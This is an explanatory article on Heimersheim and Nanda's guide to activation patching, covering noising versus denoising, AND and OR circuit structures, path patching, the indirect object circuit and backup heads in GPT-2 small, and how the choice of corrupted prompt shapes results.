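# Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to using and interpreting activation patching

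## What the guide is and how a patching experiment works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, it depends on something in the activations that were replaced. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Other names for it include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

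*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, is a short guide to running patching experiments and interpreting their results. Heimersheim took a PhD in astronomy at Cambridge before moving into interpretability. FAR.AI's profile page *Stefan Heimersheim* lists posts at Apollo Research, FAR.AI and now Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Nanda at Google DeepMind too. The guide grew out of "Everything Activation Patching", a memo sent in July 2023 to scholars at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, and was made public in April 2024. In the forum edition, Heimersheim describes it as a write-up of the pair's "experience and opinions" for people who already know the basic idea, and refers beginners to a tutorial first.

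The guide's advice comes from practice, and most of its examples are imaginary circuits with two or three parts. Its one real experiment is a layer-by-layer sweep of GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which illustrates how different ways of measuring the output behave. The systematic experiments are in an earlier paper by Zhang and Nanda (2023). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares ways of altering the prompt and ways of scoring the output across several tasks, including factual recall and basic arithmetic. However, it defines patching only as going from the intact prompt into the altered one, so the guide's advice about which direction to patch in is based on argument and its authors' experience.

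### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to.

Two kinds of layer do the adding. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, compares it with keys from that position and the earlier ones, and brings over a mixture of values from wherever the match is strong. An MLP layer is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model behind many of the experiments in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. If $x_i$ is the residual stream entering attention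 layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}(x_i)$ is what head $j$ of that layer computes from it, the stream leaving the attention layer is

$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It then computes probabilities from them.

The sum makes patching convenient because an experimenter can swap out one term, such as the output of a single head, and leave the other terms alone. Here, "component" means anything one can swap this way: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or the whole residual stream at one layer and position.

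### The six steps

The guide's running example is a factual recall experiment to find which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda break it into six steps.

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one key fact. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ in the landmark and in nothing else.
2. Choose which activations to patch, for instance the outputs of the MLP layers.
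3. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save those activations. This is the source run.
4. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. This is the destination run.
5. See how the output has moved, for instance in the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". It typically lands somewhere between what the model gives for the two prompts without any patching.
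6. Repeat for every other activation of interest, for instance one MLP layer after another.

If overwriting the output of one MLP layer shifts the prediction a long way from Rome towards Paris, that output carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the model was using it. The source run happens only once, and testing each component then requires one more run. In GPT-2 small, that means 12 runs to test all the MLP layers and 144 to test all the attention heads.

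Either prompt can be the source of the copied activations. In a typical setup, the clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

An older way to test a component is ablation, which in its simplest form sets the component's activation to zero. But an activation in the Colosseum run encodes that the sentence is in English, that it states where something is, and that the thing is the Colosseum. Zeroing removes all of this information, so performance drops if the model needed any of it, and the experimenter cannot tell which part mattered. The Louvre sentence is also in English and also states a location, so patching in an activation from that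 run should change only the landmark.

Patching from a different source prompt isolates a different fact. For example, "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark but changes the language. A third pair of prompts keeps the landmark and the language the same, but one should be completed with the city the Colosseum is in and the other with the country. Patching between them finds the components that determine which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves.

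### Finding a circuit and testing it

The usual goal is to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, the experimenter has no firm hypothesis and patches one component at a time, often across every layer and position, to see which parts are involved. In confirmatory patching, the experimenter checks a proposed circuit by patching many components together. One version overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the behaviour should persist.

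Their example of the second mode is *Causal Scrubbing*, a method Redwood Research introduced in 2022. A hypothesis matches parts of the model with the steps of a simple program, which implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a model takes a list of numbers as input, the hypothesis might be that activation A records whether the first number is greater than 3 and that activation C is irrelevant. If that is right, then on an input whose first number is greater than 3, replacing A with its value from any other such input should not hurt performance, and neither should replacing C with its value from any input at all. The algorithm randomly picks replacements that the hypothesis permits, applies them throughout the model in the same run, and measures how much of the performance remains.

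This test proved demanding. Redwood Research applied it to induction heads, which continue repeated text by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In a two-layer model, the standard account of these heads recovered 35% of the performance. A revised account, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of the first layer's output, recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later called negative results its core contribution. He suspected that few people had built on it partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

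### From coarse patches to single paths

For exploratory work, the guide recommends starting with coarse patches to the residual stream, then patching the outputs of individual heads and MLP layers, then perhaps neurons, and finally the connections between components. Finer searches involve many more possible patches. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 180 combinations of layer and position at which to patch the residual stream, and 2,160 combinations of head and position. It has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one sits in a later layer than the other, even before counting the positions at which they communicate. A patch to the residual stream also replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position, so a few coarse patches can show where a finer search is worthwhile. For large models, the guide also mentions attribution patching, a fast approximation.

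The last stage, path patching, needs more explanation. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream: once a head's output changes, every later layer that reads it changes too. In path patching only one chosen target receives the altered activation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, devised the technique to separate a head's direct influence on the output from influence that passes through other heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their illustration is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

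$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label yields

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

An experimenter tests the route through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ by using the other prompt at $x_3$ and the original prompt in the remaining three places.

The same formula clarifies the contrast between mediation and amplification, which Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain what path patching is for. Let $f_0$ be component A, $f_1$ a later component B, and C the output. In mediation, A affects C only through B. In amplification, A affects C directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or partly cancels it. An ordinary patch on A switches $x_1$ and $x_3$ together, so the output changes in both cases and the experiment can't distinguish them. Switching $x_1$ alone distinguishes them, because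 it changes the output only under amplification.

Path patching can also serve as a confirmatory test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried it on induction heads, using a scale on which 0% means a hypothesis does no better than the claim that the heads are irrelevant. The paths in the simplest hypothesis explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the token at their own position raised the figure to 48.6%.

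### The indirect object task

The guide draws throughout on indirect object identification (IOI), a common test case in work on patching. In this task, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also chose the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier studies provide results for comparison.

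A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | records which token came just before |
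| Duplicate token | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals that this name has occurred already, and where |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | gives the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | the last token | the second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | the last token | "Mary" | copies the name it attends to into the prediction |
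| Negative name mover | the last token | names, as name movers do | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | the last token | varies from head to head | takes over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

They found these heads by path patching backwards from the output, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. First they patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) greatly reduced Mary's lead over John; these are the name movers. Patching either of two others greatly increased it. These are the negative name movers, which may help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Next they patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Finally,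 they patched the paths into the values of those four heads and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

Simple component patching probably would not have got as far. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time on the same task, all the heads they detected belonged to the known circuit, but they missed others, including name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

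Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they knocked out all three known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, some of which had been doing something different, began to copy the name instead. The team suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was the cause, but did not test the idea.

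### Uptake

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents an open-source library that uses the guide's vocabulary to study reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. Its patching function takes two answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they did not. Noising mode copies activations from the worse answer into the run on the better one to measure which components are necessary for the high score. Denoising mode copies activations from the better answer into the run on the worse one to measure which components are sufficient. A third mode, zero ablation, is for cases without a pair to compare.

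Nadaf credits Heimersheim for the technique and notes that preference data already contain the contrasting pairs. But these pairs are much less closely matched than the Colosseum and the Louvre. Two answers to one question may differ in length and tone as well as accuracy, so a large effect shows that a component matters to the score, but not which of those differences it responds to.

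## What noising and denoising each show about a circuit

A denoising patch copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. A noising patch copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric, and that a component can pass either one while failing the other.

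### AND gates and OR gates

The guide illustrates this with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C feeds the output. Suppose C = A AND B, so C works only if both of its inputs do. Noising A, B or C in the clean run stops C from working, so noising finds all three components. In the corrupted run, A and B are both wrong. Denoising either one leaves the other wrong, so the output changes only when C is denoised.

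Now suppose that either input is enough, so that C = A OR B. Denoising A restores the output, as does denoising B or C. But noising A changes nothing, because B still supplies what C needs, and noising B fails for the same reason. Only noising C breaks the behaviour. (The guide has a slip here: its bullet on noising an OR gate twice says "denoising" where the case it describes is noising.)

| Circuit | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
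|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads work in parallel, as backup heads do. An experimenter exploring a model for the first time doesn't know which kind they will find, so a sweep that uses only noising or only denoising can systematically miss some components.

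### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

The guide's longer example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head 0 in layer 0 (L0H0) copies the embedding of "Nobel" (the vector the model starts from for that word) to the position of "Peace". Neuron 42 in layer 1 (L1N42) responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters for this completion. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

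Noising shows that the head's output, the neuron's output and both embeddings are all necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", and restoring the "Peace" embedding brings back "Peace" but not "Nobel". Neither is enough alone because the circuit is an AND gate. Restoring the neuron's output works because its clean activation was computed from a clean head output and clean embeddings. Any denoised component's activation likewise reflects clean versions of every layer before it, so a successful denoising patch late in a model is weak evidence about where the important computation happened.

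Denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which is a set of components that everything flowing from input to output passes through. The neuron is a cross-section on its own. The head's output and the "Peace" embedding form another, and the two embeddings form a third. Restoring any complete cross-section restores the behaviour.

With path patching, denoising and noising require different numbers of paths. The circuit has three connections: "Nobel" to the head, the head to the neuron, and "Peace" to the neuron. In the corrupted run, denoising only needs to restore the two that start from the words. Once the head receives "Nobel", it passes the signal on to the neuron, because nothing interferes with the connection between them. Noising corrupts every path except a chosen few, which must include all three connections in the circuit. If the path from head to neuron were corrupted,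 the neuron would receive a corrupted signal whatever the head had computed.

Neither test shows what information each path carries. To find out, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest corrupting one word at a time, which amounts to a small causal scrubbing test. Prompts of the form "Nobel Y" keep the first word and randomise the second, and "X Peace" prompts do the reverse. If the route through the head carries only the first word, activations from a "Nobel Y" prompt should work there as well as the originals. Likewise, if the direct route from "Peace" to the neuron carries only the second word, activations from an "X Peace" prompt should work there.

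### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the two effects. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output score, where $r$ is the prompt that the rest of the model runs on and $m$ is the prompt that the component's activation comes from, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

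$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0),$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0),$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction},$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0).$$

The interaction is the part of the component's effect that depends on the state of everything else. We can use component A in the AND and OR gates to check that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. The output is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. In the AND gate, the output is 1 only in the fully clean run, so the denoising effect is 0, the interaction is 1, and the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. In the OR gate, the output is 0 only in the fully corrupted run, so the denoising effect is 1, the interaction is −1, and the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0.

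Interactions arise in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum of that information and the component's output. The interaction would be zero if the effects of changing the component and changing everything else added up. It also shrinks when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from hand-written programs. Circuit-finding methods are often tested on such models, so a method can do well on them without having to handle interactions.

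The team patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in both directions on 1,000 indirect object sentences, taking the corrupted activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The effects below are measured in logit difference, and L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
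| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |

L9H9 is the most important head in the model by denoising, but its effect nearly disappears under noising. Noising L9H6, one of the three name movers, slightly improves performance, so a ranking based on noising would put it near the bottom. Noising also ranks the backup heads too low. Four of them behave much like name movers, yet they rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

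Denoising misses heads at the other end of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only L5H5 there. This happens because these heads affect the output through other heads. Patching L5H5's clean output into a corrupted run restores the signal that a name has occurred twice, but the corrupted sentence contains neither John nor Mary, so the signal can't help the name movers find "Mary". L9H9's clean output, by contrast, raises the score of "Mary" directly.

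These are averages, and the effects vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

### Why AND and OR are not enough

The guide attributes the gap between noising and denoising to AND and OR structures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard these structures as two cases of something broader, because different relationships can produce interactions of the same sign. For example, the induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, but the induction heads help with the task and the negative name movers hurt performance.

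To tell such cases apart, the team noised heads in pairs and calculated a cross-interaction: the effect of noising both heads together, minus the effects of noising each one alone. Its sign is opposite to that of the single-component interaction. In an AND gate, noising either input or both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In an OR gate, noising either input alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 1, so it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. A negative value means that each head matters less once the other is noised, and a positive value means that it matters more.

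All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head were negative, as the guide's AND picture predicts. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover were positive. Noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 roughly halves the harm that each negative name mover does, so the positive sign reflects damage by one head that depends on another. An AND gate doesn't describe this dependence, and neither does an OR gate, despite the positive sign, because the heads are not substitutes for each other.

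Even genuine redundancy tends to be partial. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The two layers overlap in function, as the inputs to an OR gate do, but each also matters on its own.

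### Searching in both directions

If noising and denoising each miss a different kind of component, using both is an obvious remedy. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies both to edges, the connections between components. It also adds another type of gate, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately, so removing one lowers the output by that input's share. Noising and denoising each find all of an ADDER gate's inputs.

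Their method runs a circuit-finding algorithm once with noising and once with denoising. It labels edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, because if noising returns many more, the method mislabels some ADDER edges as AND.

Most circuit-finding algorithms use noising alone, so they miss one of the two components in an OR gate. If a greedy algorithm corrupts A first, the output doesn't change because B is intact, and the algorithm discards A. When it then corrupts B with A still corrupted, the output breaks down, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour, but which component it includes depends on the order of the search.

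Chen and colleagues tested the combined search in GPT-2 small with three algorithms and three tasks, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. It found more complete circuits than noising alone, meaning that removing them from the model damaged its performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. Faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit by itself reproduces the model's output, was about the same as with noising alone. This would be expected, since one input to each OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage. The OR-gate inputs that noising alone misses would matter most to someone who wanted to disable a behaviour, because the model could still use them to produce it.

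The labels fit earlier findings on the indirect object task. AND gates typically joined heads with different roles, and OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role.

### Backup heads

Backup heads are the guide's main example of an OR gate in a real model, and they make a noised name mover look less important than it is. But the compensation is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda write that if a component adds X to the logits, backups restore about 0.7X when it is gone, and the remaining loss of 0.3X is usually large enough to see.

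The 0.7 comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the changes in later layers. In the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Backup attention was only part of this. Some late MLP layers normally push the top answer down, and they did so less once its logit had fallen. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from these MLP layers. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of producing backup heads, cannot be the general explanation.

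The figure for whole layers in one model doesn't carry over to heads in another on the indirect object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that GPT-2 small's three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. Zeroing all three lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. That is about a ninth of their direct contribution, compared with three tenths for the layers. The eight known backups accounted for roughly half of the compensation, as their contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Most of the rest came from heads outside both groups, including the negative name movers, whose suppression weakens once the name movers are gone.

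Gong and colleagues used this to find backup heads. They zeroed each of the other 141 heads, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model.

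That comparison overstates how hidden the backups are. Simply correlating each head's activity with the name movers' activity, also in the intact model, gave 0.93. Only four of the eight known backups were among the method's top eight. Still, the heads it chose account for much of the compensation. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their normal outputs, so they could not compensate, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90.

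Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined each of the known backups and found that some hardly act as backups at all. Of the four that behave like name movers, three (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers are in place. L9H0 is in the same layer as two of the name movers and an earlier layer than the third, so it cannot read their output and has little opportunity to respond. Other heads changed more. Without the name movers, the effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effect of L11H2, which normally hurts performance, went from −0.36 to +0.24.

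The type of ablation is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Gong and colleagues set activations to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied them from sentences with unrelated names. But when Gong and colleagues repeated their test with average activations, activations from other prompts and random activations, the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. This check is not exact, because those replacements came from ordinary indirect object sentences.

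The choice of measure probably matters more. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the model's whole output distribution, and less than 1% of each backup's effect on that measure lies in the difference between the two names. A head's effect can therefore grow considerably on one measure and barely on the other. The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because both find that the group as a whole becomes more important even though several of its members do not. On the logit difference, Gong and colleagues found that a known backup's average effect rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and the eight figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply an average rise of 0.13, more than half of it due to L11H2.

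The OR gate describes only one of the two kinds of head in this group. L10H10 supports the right name even while the name movers are working, so its clean activation is useful and denoising can find it. A head that stays inactive until the name movers fail is harder to detect. Noising it in the intact model changes nothing, and denoising it only copies over an activation from a run in which it was inactive. Gong and colleagues proved that tests of single heads in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. To find such a backup, an experimenter has to disable the name movers as well.

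Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components already push against the main ones with a fixed strength before any ablation, rather than switching on in response to it. They say that removing the main components only releases this opposition. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted that description.

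## Choosing the corrupted prompt

A patch has an effect only where the two prompts produce different activations, because overwriting an activation with an identical one changes nothing. The corrupted prompt therefore determines which parts of a behaviour an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which continues with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which continues with "America". Patching between these prompts finds the components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. The components that identify the answer as a country, or the subject as a political leader, may be just as essential, but patching misses them because they do the same thing in both runs. Finding them would take a different corrupted prompt, such as one about Merkel's year of birth.

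### Alternatives to a corrupted prompt

Some techniques need only the clean prompt. They differ from noising and denoising in what the experimenter inserts.

| Technique | What is inserted | Destination run | What the experimenter looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | clean prompt | what breaks the behaviour |
| Mean ablation | the activation's average over a dataset | clean prompt | what breaks the behaviour |
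| Gaussian noise corruption | activations from the clean run | clean prompt with random noise added to its embeddings | what restores the behaviour |
| Noising | activations from the corrupted run | clean prompt | what breaks the behaviour |
| Denoising | activations from the clean run | corrupted prompt | what restores the behaviour |

Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the mean can also be a value that no input produces.

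Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced Gaussian noise corruption in 2022 to study factual recall. They called it causal tracing, but Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name because other researchers use it for denoising in general. The method is convenient because it doesn't require a second prompt, but it's very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng's team used, the model can still give the correct answer, so there is nothing for a patch to restore.

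The guide recommends corrupted prompts over ablation mainly because they let the researcher control what changes between prompts, as in the comparison of prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre. A secondary reason is that they tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

### Five ways to corrupt an indirect object sentence

The guide lists several corruptions of the sentence in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The examples below show only the names.

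| Change | Example | Correct answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a name, keep the structure | John and Alice … John | Alice | where the model represents the names |
| Swap the roles | John and Mary … Mary | John | which name is the answer, and its position |
| Swap the positions | Mary and John … Mary | John | which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Break the pattern | John and Mary … Alice | none | whether a name is repeated at all |
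| Replace all the names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | none | every component involved in the task |

The second and third rows show how two corruptions can separate the answer's position from its identity. In the clean sentence, the answer is the second name. Swapping the roles makes the first name the answer, while swapping the positions changes the answer but keeps it in second place. A component that responds to the role swap but not the position swap is probably tracking the answer's position.

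The guide confusingly describes the position swap as leaving the subject and indirect object unchanged, but its example makes Mary the subject. Taken literally, the description fits "Mary and John … John", which would trace the answer's position rather than its identity.

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploratory patching, because these show more specifically what each component is tracking. Narrow changes also make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, which helps because denoising tends to find too few components and noising too many.

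Confirmatory patching needs a wide range of prompts that together vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to compute. If the prompts differ too little, the behaviour can survive noising everything outside the circuit even when the circuit is incomplete. Suppose a proposed circuit for the Merkel sentence left out the components that establish that the answer is a country. Noising those components with activations from the Biden sentence would barely change them, so the incomplete circuit would pass.

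### Gaussian noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones of the same token length so every position in the two prompts lines up. To test factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject of each prompt with one method or the other, then restored the MLP layers at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

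The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, which fits the claim by Meng's team that early-middle MLP layers retrieve facts, but the peak barely stood out under replacement. When Zhang and Nanda varied the number of layers they restored together, the peaks under noise were two to five times as high as those under replacement.

A higher peak isn't necessarily misleading, and they don't claim it is. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the pattern reversed on addition and subtraction, with replacement giving peaks up to four times as sharp as the other method's. The two methods nearly matched on multiplication. These results show that the choice of corruption can change where a behaviour appears to be located, but they don't show which location is right.

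The indirect object task is more informative because earlier work had established what many of the heads do. Zhang and Nanda either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to its embedding. In clean runs, an average of 0.58 of the name movers' attention went to the correct name. Changing the name kept this pattern but swapped the two names. With noise, 0.26 of the attention went to the correct name and 0.21 to the other.

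Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention. This brought the logit difference to 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. If noise had removed only the information about which name was repeated, restoring these heads should have worked about as well in both cases. They suspect that noise also sends other corrupted information to the name movers.

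Adding noise even made a useful duplicate token head, L0H10, look harmful. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly, and it lost most of its usual attention to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda describe their evidence as tentative but recommend replacing words instead of adding noise whenever suitable replacements are available.

Their choice of which words to corrupt also mattered. When they corrupted the second "John", no combination of method and metric detected more than one of the three name movers. They then replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and kept the second "John", as in "Alice and Bob … John". With logit difference as the metric, this corruption revealed all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads.

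As with the sentences about three unrelated names, the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so only heads that act directly on the score for "Mary" have much effect. An experimenter who used only one of these corruptions would have missed a large part of the circuit.

### How far apart the prompts should be

The distance between the prompts also affects how much the direction of patching matters. Noising and denoising effects differ by an interaction effect, for which Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved an upper limit:

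$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, K.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output when the prompt changes, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between the runs, and it is zero if that computation is linear there. For a given $K$, halving both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ cuts the limit to a quarter.

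The team measured the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads, where 1 means perfect agreement. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. For indirect object sentences, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it replaced all of them. In GPT-2 medium, replacing all the names lowered the correlation to 0.15.

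The rankings can agree and still omit part of the circuit, so high agreement alone doesn't show that close prompts give a more trustworthy picture. With the names swapped, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when all the names are replaced. After a swap, a name still occurs twice in each prompt, so the repetition that these heads signal is still there.

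Some close prompts don't have this effect. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary", denoising detected one of the two main induction heads. The kind of swap may explain the difference, because these heads also carry information about where the repeated name first occurred. Changing one word alters which earlier name is repeated, and therefore that position, while exchanging the names throughout the sentence leaves the position unchanged.

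The guide's rule therefore involves a trade-off. With close prompts, patching in either direction gives much the same ranking, but it may miss components that process what the prompts have in common. More of the circuit responds when the prompts are distant, but noising and denoising then identify different parts of it, so both are necessary. Trying several corrupted prompts, as the guide advises, lets an experimenter keep each change small without relying on one comparison. For example, "John and Mary … Alice" changes a single word but removes the repetition, so patching with it should reveal the induction heads again.

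### Whether patched activations stay natural

In a prompt-based patch, every copied activation comes from a real run, but the resulting combination may never occur in a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for patches that replace some of the numbers in an activation and keep the rest. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. With enough patches, the same problem arises for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

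Replacing a head's entire output avoids mixing coordinates from the two prompts within that output. But the model then adds the output to the other prompt's residual stream, so later layers may still receive a sum that would not normally occur.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift for three other interventions, all of which moved activations away from their natural distribution. One was mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of activation. They did not measure ordinary patches of whole components.

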